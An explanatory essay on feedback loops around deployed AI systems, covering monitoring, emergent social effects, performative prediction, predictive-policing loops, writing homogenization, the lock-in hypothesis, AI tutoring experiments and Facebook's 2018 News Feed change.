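# Tracking the social effects of AI systems in use and revising what counts as success

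## What a feedback loop about a deployed AI system consists of

A feedback loop about a deployed AI system is a cycle in which people gather information about the system's effects, judge those effects against a standard, and then change either the system or the standard. Software firms monitored their products in use long before modern AI. AI gives them more reason to, because the same input can produce different outputs, and because tests before release take place mostly in controlled settings that leave out what real users do. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found wide agreement that somebody should keep measuring after release, but much less agreement on how to do it.

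Deployment is the phase in which an organisation puts a system into operation. It can happen in stages. Rao and colleagues count even partial working operation as deployment, so a trial with 500 users qualifies. A deployed system consists of the model (the trained program that turns an input into an output), the product around it, its settings, and the people through whom it has its effects. Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) illustrate this in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* with BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot that combined several models with filters for unsafe messages. One of those filters depended on feedback from users. They argue that a separate report on each part would not have explained how the chatbot behaved.

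### Outputs, outcomes and social effects

Suppose a city puts an AI benefits adviser on its website. Residents describe their circumstances, and the adviser lists the benefits they can probably claim and the papers they will need. This reply is an output. An outcome is what happens to a resident afterwards, such as a 74-year-old widow receiving her heating allowance or giving up halfway through the form. A social effect is a wider change, such as older people across the city no longer expecting help from the council, or charities closing their advice desks because fewer people come in.

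The distinction between outputs and outcomes comes from the evaluation of aid projects. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) describes outputs as a project's products and services, and outcomes as the short-term and medium-term effects of those outputs. It adds that outputs are within the control of the team doing the work. The city, for example, can rewrite the adviser's reply immediately but cannot file the widow's claim for her. INTRAC's *Outputs outcomes and impact* (2024), a guide for evaluators, treats the boundary between outcomes and wider impact as largely a matter of judgement.

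AI researchers have adopted the division of effects into orders, but they don't quite agree on what each order covers. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes first-order effects (immediate outputs), second-order effects (longer-term consequences of deployment) and third-order effects (broader changes that follow from AI's role in society). *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026), a later framework by an overlapping group, uses "tertiary" for changes in productivity, profit and return on investment, which can all occur inside one company. For social effects specifically, Mehta and colleagues use a definition from older research on construction projects: the impact of a project or policy on individuals and groups within a community, or on the community as a whole.

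The rungs matter because different studies reach different ones. In *Reality Check*, benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions run on a computer, reach only outputs, while programme evaluation, which examines whether a scheme works for the people it is meant for, can reach outcomes and social effects. A more careful benchmark would still reach only outputs. *CIRCLE* gives the example of psychological harm among people who rely heavily on chatbots, which it attributes to many exchanges over time rather than to any single reply. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) also asks whether the use of AI creates value or merely shifts a burden, which accuracy scores cannot show. For example, the city's telephone queue may shrink because library staff now spend their afternoons helping people with forms.

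### The steps of the loop

The benefits adviser passed its launch tests, with 96% of its answers matching the rulebook against a target of 95%. In the first months, calls to the benefits office fell by a third, while heating-allowance claims from residents over 70 fell from 300 a month to 210.

That drop is a signal, meaning any recorded information that may indicate an effect. The city has it only because the claims office keeps its own count, and without that count the loop would never have started. The adviser's logs contain only conversations, so they don't show when someone fails to file a claim. Some of the people who gave up may even have clicked the thumbs-up button, since the answer they got was correct.

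A signal still needs interpretation. A mild winter could have cut claims by 30 per cent, and so could a fault in the online form. Staff therefore telephone 60 residents who asked the adviser about the allowance and never claimed, and 38 of them describe the same experience: the reply listed eleven documents, and they stopped there. Had the city skipped the calls, it might have spent its money on posters advertising the allowance to people who already knew about it. (Sixty conversations make the document list a good suspect. They do not prove that it caused the whole fall.)

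The next step is to compare the figure with a standard, because 210 claims a month is neither good nor bad on its own. The city has a rule that no age group's claims for a benefit should fall by more than a tenth when a service moves online, which sets the minimum at 270. Without a rule like this, the meeting about the figures turns into an argument over whether there is a problem.

Somebody must then decide what to do, and organisations often have no plan for this. At Rao and colleagues' workshops, one participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Lancaster University's glossary entry *Feedback* defines the term as information about the results of a process that is used to change the process. By that definition, an organisation that charts its results but does not act on them has no feedback loop. In the city, the head of the benefits service has the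 authority to act and orders a shorter reply that begins with the two documents a resident needs to open a claim.

An order to change the adviser's instructions does not affect residents until someone makes the edit. If the contract lets only the supplier edit them, and the supplier does so twice a year, residents may go on reading the old list for months after the decision.

The last step is to look again. Three months later, claims are back up to 285 a month, well above the floor, but the office now refuses 12 per cent of them as incomplete, up from 5 per cent. Before the adviser, 300 claims a month led to about 285 awards, and now 285 claims lead to about 251. If the city had stopped looking once the edit went live, it would have recorded a full recovery even though 34 fewer households a month were getting the money.

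Engineers use loops with the same outline. In 1927 Harold Black stabilised vacuum-tube amplifiers by returning the output to the input, comparing it with the desired value and correcting the difference. A component in the amplifier makes this comparison against an undisputed value, whereas in the city people make it with partial information and may disagree about what they want.

### Changing the system and changing the standard

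The city has now succeeded by its own rule, since 285 claims is within 10% of 300. The rule is flawed because it counts claims filed rather than allowances paid.

*Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (Argyris, 1982; first printed in 1977) supplies the usual vocabulary for this. In Argyris's account, an organisation learns to the extent that it finds and corrects errors. Single-loop learning corrects errors without changing the goal, as when a thermostat set to 68 degrees switches the heating on and off. Double-loop learning also questions the goal, such as whether 68 is the right setting. For the city, single-loop learning means editing the reply until claims recover. Double-loop learning means measuring success by allowances paid instead of claims filed, or asking whether an adviser that only responds to questions can serve people who have not heard of the allowance.

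Argyris thought that most organisations suppress double-loop learning, often without realising it. One reason he gave is that senior managers cannot take in every case, so they rely on abstract figures that describe results but not how they came about. A clerk at the counter who watched three people give up in one morning knows how it happened, but her knowledge is private and hard to compare with anyone else's. The other is that people have reason to withhold or doctor information before passing it up when an error calls the goal itself into question or will get a person or department into trouble.

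Argyris's main illustration is a large newspaper whose top managers treated one another as rivals. Most of them wanted a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system. Argyris doubted that either would help, but arranged the technical advice anyway. A year later, some errors had gone, but the harder ones were more difficult to see because the managers' rivalry had become part of the new system. This is one consultant's account of one firm, with no comparison, so it cannot show how common the pattern is. It does give a reason to doubt that more measurement will by itself lead an organisation to question its goals. Argyris classified information systems, quality control and even audits of quality control as single-loop.

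Changing a standard also does not always count as learning. If the city had missed its floor of 270 and responded by lowering it to 200, it would have learned nothing about heating allowances.

### Control, behaviour and exogenous feedback

The city's feedback loop runs through telephone calls and meetings. Feedback can also run through the software or the world around it, whether or not anyone has arranged it. The standard classification comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) tries out actions and adjusts its rule for choosing them (the policy) to collect more of a numerical reward. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of feedback, also starting with a thermostat.

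In control feedback, a thermostat measures the temperature and switches the furnace on or off by a fixed rule. In behaviour feedback, the rule changes with experience. A smart thermostat measures how steadily it has held the temperature and adjusts how quickly it turns on the furnace next time. Exogenous feedback occurs when the surrounding domain changes in response to the device. Finer control over heating may change what people regard as a comfortable home and the electrical load on a region.

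*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), which also proposes a document format for recording such changes, applies the scheme to dialogue agents, meaning chatbots built on large language models. Control feedback occurs as the model runs. The model produces the next piece of text from the text so far, and the user's answer becomes part of what it responds to. Behaviour feedback occurs when developers use conversation data, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, to retrain the model or rewrite its instructions. For exogenous feedback, the paper cites the effects that chatbots were already having on web search, content recommendation and various kinds of professional writing.

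Exogenous feedback is the hardest of these to see, and the mathematics of reinforcement learning makes the reason fairly plain. The agent looks for the policy with the largest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴴr_H

where r is the reward at each step, H is the last step that counts (the planning horizon), and γ is a discount, usually below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward 50 steps away has about half of one per cent of the weight of an immediate one. A social effect can therefore drop out of the calculation because the reward has no term for it, because it is missing from what the agent observes, or because it arrives after the horizon or so late that the discount has all but erased it. For a chatbot, in the analogy that Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues draw, the observations are whatever part of the conversation fits into the model's working memory,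 and the reward may be a user's rating. A charity closing its advice desk across town appears in neither.

Developers can easily misread the feedback that does eventually reach them. For example, residents might discover which phrasings get a favourable reply from the benefits adviser and share them on a local forum. The engineers would then notice that incoming questions no longer resemble the ones they tested on. They would call this distribution shift, and the routine remedy is to retrain on the newer questions. But the term doesn't identify what caused the shift. Gilbert and colleagues' concept of exogenous feedback directs attention to the system's own role in setting off the change. Engineers who retrain without considering that role may strengthen it.

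They accept that an agent able to predict such changes could in principle take them into account. But they doubt this would work in practice, because the agent would need rich enough observations and a long enough horizon, and they conclude that some exogenous feedback is unavoidable. They argue from how these systems are built and give illustrative examples, but they don't estimate how large the effects are. Still, their argument is a good explanation of why a developer's own data can miss these effects.

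A smart thermostat learns only in Argyris's single-loop sense, because its target temperature stays fixed. Once the device has changed what people mean by comfort, hitting the old target more accurately will not show what the new one should be.

### Monitoring and the practices next to it

Monitoring supplies the signals for a feedback loop. Rao and colleagues define monitoring broadly, as any measurement of a system in operation, continuous or not. In pre-release evaluation, evaluators measure the system before anyone depends on it, so they can examine its outputs thoroughly but can only forecast outcomes. An audit checks whether a system conforms to an existing standard or regulation, often over a period that has already ended. Incident response is the work of containing and repairing a particular failure and preventing a repeat.

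An organisation can do all four competently and still miss exogenous feedback. To keep monitoring tractable, Rao and colleagues limit their definition to the AI system and the components that interact with it directly. They leave out societal indicators and wider economic trends, although one of their six monitoring categories concerns large-scale impacts. Monitoring within those limits would detect a drop in the adviser's accuracy, but not the closing of the charities' advice desks. To learn about the closures, someone at the council would have to think of phoning the charities.

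## Effects that appear only at scale or over time

An emergent effect of a deployed system is one that comes from many uses, from long use or from people adapting to the system, and that nobody could find by inspecting one output. For example, charities might close their advice desks because a city's AI adviser has taken their visitors, even though the thousands of conversations people had with it may all have gone well.

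The last clause gives a practical test: an effect is emergent if an expert could not predict it from a single reply, however long she studied it. The effect of the adviser's list of eleven documents was not emergent, because an experienced benefits clerk could have read that one reply and predicted that older people would give up. The city was slow to notice the fall in claims, but the cause was visible in the reply from the first day. The charity closures were emergent because they depended on how many residents used the adviser and how the charities responded, which no single reply could show.

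A malfunction, by contrast, is an output that breaks the system's own specification, such as a wrong income limit. It may be so rare that testers need 100,000 replies to find it, but anyone who sees it can recognise it. Data drift, or distribution shift, is a change in the data that may have nothing to do with the system, as when a new benefits law changes what residents ask. "Emergent capabilities" are abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, that large models have and smaller models of the same design lack. They are properties of the model, and a developer can test for them before release.

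### Where emergent effects come from

Some effects are too small to notice in one person but add up across millions. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, compares them to lead in food. Nobody can taste it, but small amounts accumulate and cause mental health problems, and enough of those can weaken whole institutions. Suppose a chatbot led each user to make one fewer phone call to a friend every year. No user would notice, and a trial with 300 volunteers would almost certainly miss it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) counted 700 million weekly users in July 2025, and across that many people the effect would be 700 million fewer calls a year.

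When several institutions use the same model, its mistakes can exclude the same people from all of them. Suppose three banks each wrongly reject one creditworthy applicant in 20. If their mistakes are independent, all three reject the same applicant only once in 8,000 cases. If they all buy the same model, they make the same mistakes, and one creditworthy applicant in 20 cannot borrow from any of them. Each bank's error rate is 5 per cent either way, so no bank could detect the problem from its own records. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) calls this reliance on a shared decision rule algorithmic monoculture.

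People also change what they do because a system exists. They find new uses for it or stop going where they used to go for help. Burtch cites research on the decline of online communities where programmers answered one another's questions. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead, the community loses a member even if the answer is good.

Institutions then reorganise around the new habits. A council that sees fewer people at its counter may close it, leaving residents who dislike the adviser with nowhere else to go. Critch and Russell compare this kind of dependence to that of ants that feed on acacia trees and eventually lose the ability to digest anything else. They also describe effects that no single company is responsible for, such as the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off US shares within minutes. People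 later reversed the damage, but a firm that monitored only its own algorithm would have been unlikely to foresee the crash.

### When a model changes what it predicts

Adaptation has a worked-out mathematical theory. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome it is about. In their example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The data therefore depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the data that the world produces while that model is in use. Retraining repeats one step:

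θₜ₊₁ = the settings with the smallest expected error on D(θₜ)

In other words, each new model is the best fit to the world that the previous model helped to make.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives the example of a video platform that predicts how long people will watch a given video. The platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently, which raises their watch time. In a toy model of this platform, the watch time in minutes is 10 + 0.5 × the last prediction, and engineers retrain after every round by setting the new prediction to the watch time they just observed.

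| Round | Prediction in use | Watch time that follows | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| Limit | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The error halves every round, and the prediction converges to the value that equals its own result, p = 10 + 0.5p, which gives p = 20. Engineers who monitor accuracy would see steady improvement and eventually a perfect score. Over the same period, people have gone from watching for 10 minutes to watching for 20, which the accuracy figures don't show. The calculation also doesn't show whether 20 minutes is better or worse than 10.

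If an outcome equals a + b × the last prediction, the resting point is a/(1 − b). Hardt proves that plain retraining approaches this point only if b lies between −1 and 1. With a = 10 and b = 1, the prediction rises by 10 every round. A negative b describes self-defeating predictions, as when drivers jam the route an app recommends. With a = 10 and b = −0.5, the predictions run 0, 10, 5, 7.5 and approach about 6.7.

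Hardt also shows that the history of retraining can reveal the feedback. In the toy model, the prediction first rises by 10 and then by 5, and dividing the second step by the first gives b, or 0.5. Subtracting the feedback from the later prediction recovers the original 10. An engineer who kept the old models could therefore work out how much the system had changed the outcomes it predicts, provided nothing else was changing. If viewers' tastes drift on their own, or if their response to the platform varies between rounds, the ratio no longer isolates the feedback.

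A stable model also may not have the lowest error. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias shifts towards whatever the model predicts. To put numbers into their formulas, suppose the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time without the model's influence, and the prediction shifts that rate modestly. Retraining settles at a prediction of 72.2 per cent, which is exactly how often heads then comes up. But a prediction of 75 per cent has a slightly lower average squared error, although heads comes up only 72.5 per cent of the time, because the overstated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. A developer who chose the most accurate model, counting its own influence, would therefore choose one that makes people more predictable.

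These results are proofs about models. Perdomo and colleagues tested theirs on a real data set but simulated the response, and the 0.5 in the toy model is made up. How strongly people respond to an actual system has to be measured.

### Traffic and patrols

Gilbert and colleagues trace congested roads in Los Gatos, a suburban community in California, directly to drivers and indirectly to routing algorithms that predicted a short cut without allowing for how badly it would cope with heavy use. The congestion is emergent because the advice was correct for the first driver who took it and became wrong only when many others received it too. The app's own data would show the longer travel times of drivers stuck in the short cut, but not a resident who can't get out of her driveway. Gilbert and colleagues use the town as an illustration and do not estimate how much of the traffic the apps caused.

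Predictive policing software can distort the crime records it relies on. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models software that uses past crime data to decide where to send officers. The model is an urn holding balls of two colours, one for each of two areas. Each day, a ball drawn at random determines where an officer goes, and if the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour is added. Suppose officers find a crime on 10 per cent of visits to area A and 11 per cent of visits to area B. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send about 52 per cent of them to B. In the long run, the urn model sends all of them to B, because crime in A is recorded only when an officer goes there. If the two areas have identical crime rates, the split settles at a random value that depends on the starting number of balls of each colour.

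Crime stays constant throughout, unlike watch time in the video example. But the outcome passes the same test for an emergent effect, since each day's choice is reasonable given the records so far. The forecasts would also look accurate to anyone who checked them against the crimes officers found, because officers find crime where they go.

Ensign and colleagues applied their urn model of patrol allocation to estimates of drug use in two areas of Oakland. Patrols in proportion to drug use would have put 56.7 per cent of officers in the area with more of it, but in the model all of them ended up there. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not eliminate it. They correct for this by discarding crimes that officers discover in proportion to how likely the officers were to visit the area. If 90 per cent of patrols go to one area, 90 per cent of the crimes officers find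 there are dropped. With that correction, the simulated patrols settled near the right split.

Ensign and colleagues assume that officers and residents record crime at its true rate, which they themselves consider generous. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) adds that arrests are only one of several data sources that current systems use. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days in Baltimore and found similar loops in ordinary hot-spot policing too, which sends officers to high-crime areas using simple statistics. Predictive policing was more accurate and, on average over that period, less biased, but its bias grew faster. In some versions it sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what earlier studies had suggested.

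Semsar and colleagues also describe a randomised field trial from 2018 that found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when human analysts chose the hot spots and days when an algorithm did. The trial did not examine where patrols end up after long use of the algorithm, so it did not test for the runaway loop. These studies prove the loop for the urn model and reproduce it in simulations, but none observed it in a working police force.

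### How people's uses of ChatGPT have changed

The shift in what people do with chatbots is much better documented. Chatterji and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and two universities, used a language model to classify about 1.1 million messages from consumer accounts. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53 to 73 per cent, while total traffic grew from 451 million to 2.6 billion messages a day. New users account for little of the shift, since people who had signed up early changed in much the same way. The team attributes the growth in each group's use both to better models and to "users slowly discovering new uses for existing capabilities".

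The breakdown by topic does not clearly show a turn to personal advice. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice and health, stayed at roughly 29 per cent of messages, while information seeking grew from 14 to 24 per cent and writing fell from 36 to 24 per cent. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9 per cent. A rival estimate had ranked therapy and companionship first among all uses, but it relied on posts from online forums and articles, which Chatterji and colleagues think were unrepresentative.

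A team that tracked only percentages could easily miss the growth in numbers, however. Practical guidance stayed at 29 per cent of messages, but the total grew nearly sixfold, so requests for it rose from about 130 million to 760 million a day. At the June 2025 volume, the 1.9 per cent of messages about relationships and personal matters comes to some 50 million a day. Finding out how such conversations affect people's wellbeing takes experiments.

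Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes OpenAI data in which the work share of consumer messages kept falling until December 2025. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that by August 2026 more than a billion people were using ChatGPT, people over 35 were sending a growing share of messages in almost every country, and images and other media had reached 7.8 per cent of messages after the release of a new image tool. Some of the shift away from work may be an artefact of what OpenAI counts, because its running record of use, *Signals individual data* (2026), leaves out company accounts and the coding product Codex, and so misses work that moves to them.

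The change in use was observed in consumer accounts and could not have been detected from any single message. As a result, launch tests built around office writing would cover a shrinking share of what people ask for.

### Whether people are coming to write and think alike

If millions of people take suggestions from a few models, their work may become more similar. Experiments support this for short creative tasks. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a computing conference, summarises an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which writers with access to AI-generated ideas produced better stories that were also more alike, which a writer could not notice from her own story alone. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes another experiment in which ChatGPT users each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas grew more alike because the model offered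 similar suggestions to different people.

Choosing another supplier may not help much. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reviews evidence that writing converges in style even when people use models from different companies, and concludes that the convergence is more than superficial. Burtch disagrees, at least for computer code. He analysed 61,565 submissions to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where programmers compete to solve the same data problem. His most striking example is the random seed, an arbitrary number that makes a calculation repeatable. Programmers have long liked 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among submissions that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42 per cent when ChatGPT came out to 91.9 per cent in May 2026.

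Variable names and routine steps such as loading data also became more alike, but Burtch found no similar convergence in how contestants approached the problem. He attributes this to people specifying what they care about and leaving the rest to the model. If he is right, ideas will converge wherever people start to delegate them too. Kaggle also rewards contestants for beating one another, which gives them a reason to differ that most office workers don't have.

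Convergence in writing is hard to measure outside experiments. Researchers often turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculate how close the lists are on average. Liu used this method and found that conservative users of a Reddit forum began to sound more alike after late 2022. Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined that result in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* and found that it mostly reflected comment length. Conservatives' comments had shrunk from 109 words on average in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then levelled off, and the levelling off showed up in the measure as a change in similarity. When Liu and Shu swapped every comment for a random one of equal length, 81 per cent of the difference between conservatives and liberals remained. After they controlled for length, they found that the two groups had converged between 2019 and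 2022 but stopped before ChatGPT arrived. An apparent convergence in 575,000 answers on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange was also an artefact of length.

This does not invalidate the experiments or affect other kinds of evidence, and Liu and Shu treat Doshi and Hauser's result as genuine. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* cites a study of 880,000 texts in which style became more uniform while the core content stayed the same. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that traces of an author's native language in research abstracts have weakened in the chatbot era. They weakened further when a model rewrote the abstracts, but the paper treats that test as an upper bound because few researchers have a model rewrite everything. The evidence for more uniform wording is fairly strong, while the evidence for more uniform ideas comes mainly from short experimental tasks. A narrowing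 of ideas across whole populations remains a conjecture.

### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that chatbots and their users will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs. They define lock-in as a state in which a set of ideas or values becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. The proposed mechanism is double counting. A user expresses a belief, developers train the model on such messages, and the model repeats the belief to the user, who takes it for independent confirmation and becomes more confident. Developers then train the model on the more confident messages.

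Qiu and colleagues analyze a mathematical version in which one model and N − 1 people estimate an unknown quantity. The model gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the model's opinion a weight of λ₂. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is above 1, everyone becomes certain of a wrong answer, even though fresh evidence keeps arriving. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough, and a chatbot with a billion users would need far smaller ones. But Qiu and colleagues note that trust tends to shrink as a group grows. For example, a poll of five million strangers may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends. They leave out fact-checking and anything a model learns from sources other than its users.

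One simulation used a small language model to play 100 people, each with an opinion on a contested question. They repeatedly consulted an "authority" that only summarised the group's opinions. On all four questions tested, the group ended up near one extreme. Since no new evidence entered the simulation, it shows that this feedback can push a group towards an extreme, but gives little idea of how often it would.

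The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a year of logs from a website that gave people access to OpenAI's models. It covers 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users. Qiu and colleagues arranged the concepts in users' messages in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were in the tree. They concentrated on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, diversity on these subjects fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using the older GPT-3.5-turbo.

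They also looked for sudden changes in the direction of diversity on the dates when the site switched to a new model version. On their main measure, diversity turned downwards at all three switches, although other measures gave mixed results for one of them. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures suggested less diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one fell just short of significance.

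Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Something else may have changed on the same dates, and a new version could change what people type by answering differently, without having absorbed any of their beliefs. The study measured the variety of subjects in messages, not what people believed or whether those beliefs were true. Lock-in is therefore still a conjecture, though one data set shows a possible early sign of it. Qiu and colleagues propose testing it with randomised experiments, which AI companies could run on their own chatbots and outsiders could run with a browser extension that alters the replies people see.

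## What counts as success, and why the answer changes

People judge a deployed system by a standard with four parts, which are easy to confuse. The purpose is the job the system is there to do. The conception of success is a view of what doing that job well would achieve, and for whom. The proxy is the quantity people measure because the thing they care about is hard to count. The threshold is the value the proxy has to reach.

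| | City benefits adviser | AI maths tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help residents claim benefits | Help pupils learn mathematics |
| Conception of success | Residents of every age receive what the law entitles them to | Pupils can later solve problems on their own |
| Proxy | Claims filed each month | Marks on practice problems |
| Threshold | No age group's claims fall by more than a tenth | Marks at least match those of classes without the tutor |

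Snyder Caron and Gupta (2020) argue in *The Social Contract for AI* that developers should state a system's purpose explicitly and unambiguously before deployment. This is worth doing, but a stated purpose alone does little to settle what counts as success. Two teachers can agree that an AI tutor should teach mathematics and still disagree about whether a pupil who solves equations only with its help has learned any.

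If the city starts counting allowances paid instead of claims filed, it may have changed its conception of success or only its measure. To find out which, it can check whether its verdict changes on a case whose full story is known. Say a widow files a claim, the office refuses it as incomplete, and she gets no money. Nobody at the council would have called that a success under the old rule either, so only the measure has changed. But if the council decides that it has failed a widow who receives her allowance but no longer has anyone at the counter to talk to, its conception has changed, because last year it would have counted her as a success. If the council merely lowers its floor for claims, its verdict on each widow stays the same, but it will tolerate more failures.

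Argyris's double-loop learning covers adopting a new proxy for success as well as a new conception of it, since in both cases the organisation changes its target. The two changes need different kinds of argument. An analyst can show from the records that the number of claims filed is a poor proxy for allowances paid, but whether the council owes a widow a conversation is a moral question that analysing the records can't settle.

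The single-case test works only if somebody wrote down the old conception in enough detail for a case to fail it. "Be helpful" is too vague, because any change can pass as a better way of measuring helpfulness. Van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023) describe a change in car design that raises the same difficulty in *Value Change and Technological Design*. Designers first focused on protecting the people inside the car and gradually gave more weight to cyclists and pedestrians. Van der Weij and colleagues classify this as a change in the relative priority of values, but they add that, at a higher level of abstraction, it could equally be a new specification of "safety".

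Standards change mainly because people discover that a proxy is misleading, users start using the system for other purposes, social values shift, or somebody with a different standard gains a say.

### Practice marks and exam marks

A school that gives its pupils an AI tutor will see their practice marks first. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied pupils' marks after the tutor was taken away. They ran a field experiment in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty classes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, pupils practised on set problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam on very similar problems without help.

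Only the practice period differed between classes. Some pupils had just their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was also given the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints rather than answers. The school had already assigned pupils to their ordinary classes at random, so the groups were comparable.

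An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the average marks in the classes with books only and the estimated effect of each tutor. Added together and put on a scale of 100, they come to this:

| | Practice, with help | Exam, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Books only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice marks by 48 per cent and lowered exam marks by 17 per cent. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice marks and made no detectable difference to exam marks. A school that judged them by practice marks would have bought either one. Going by the standard errors, though, the true exam loss from GPT Base could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 30 per cent, and the tiny estimated loss from GPT Tutor could just as well be a small gain.

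A survey of the pupils would not have revealed the problem. Those who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor believed they had done better in the exam than they would have without it.

Improving the model's accuracy might not have helped either. Pupils most often asked GPT Base for the answer, and when Bastani and colleagues repeatedly did the same, it was right only 51 per cent of the time. Yet its mistakes explained little of the loss in the exam. The researchers conclude that pupils mainly used GPT Base as a crutch and skipped the thinking that practice is for. If so, a tutor that always gave the right answer would make it even easier to skip that thinking.

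By the single-case test, only the proxy failed here, because no maths teacher would have called it a success when a pupil's homework improved but her exam result got worse. But someone could also challenge the conception of success, arguing that pupils will have AI for the rest of their lives and so need not be judged without it. On that view, GPT Base did well. Bastani and colleagues reply that AI makes mistakes and people need skill to catch them, and they cite the US aviation regulator's advice that pilots limit their use of autopilot. That reply was strong when the model got half the problems wrong, but it is weaker now that models rarely make mistakes in school mathematics. Anyone who still wants pupils to manage alone needs a further reason, for instance that working through problems teaches them to think.

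Other experiments have had different results. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor while they prepared for an exam from a textbook. The tutor raised their test results by 0.23 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely results spread). Students who could use it throughout did better than those who had to read on their own first, the opposite of what we would expect from the crutch theory.

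In the most recent overview, which came from Stanford in November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues reported that their repository of research on AI in education held 1,686 papers, and that they had found 52 with strong causal evidence. AI seemed more likely to help when students used it to understand new material than when they had it produce their work, though neither use helped consistently. That pattern would fit both the Turkish and German results, but this explanation is a guess because the studies also differ in subject, age group and tool.

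One study in the review compared two kinds of practice problem on a maths platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs, which were harder to enter. In supervised tests, they then did relatively worse on the kind they could paste. The review also found that students often enjoyed working with AI more without learning more, so the mismatch between pupils' impressions and their exam marks was not limited to one school. Most of the new studies took place in universities, and the follow-ups that found lasting gains came between three days and a week later. It is still unknown whether an AI tutor leaves a pupil better at mathematics after a year.

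### Facebook's "meaningful interactions"

A school can check practice marks against an exam, but Facebook had no comparable check when it changed the standard for its News Feed, the ranked list of posts that users see. In January 2018 Mosseri, then head of News Feed, announced that the feed would favour posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people". Software would predict which posts users would want to discuss with friends and show those higher up. A few months later Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, described the aim as more connection with people and less solitary consumption of media.

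Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave users' well-being as one reason. According to CJR's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* (2021), he cited research suggesting that posts from brands and publishers benefited people less than posts from friends and family. Axios' *Media Trends* reported that the company would also shift its measure of success from time spent towards engagement such as comments.

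Facebook announced both a new definition of success and a new proxy for it. An evening spent watching videos alone no longer counted as a success. But people also comment when they are furious, so a count of comments does not distinguish a friendly exchange between cousins from a quarrel between strangers.

In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents showing what Facebook staff had found after the company's 2018 algorithm change. Staff warned that the change was making the platform angrier, and company researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments, as quoted in Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021). A team of data scientists wrote of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan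 divisions' on history*. Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* describes a 2019 internal report that recorded complaints from political parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India that the change had forced them to be more negative.

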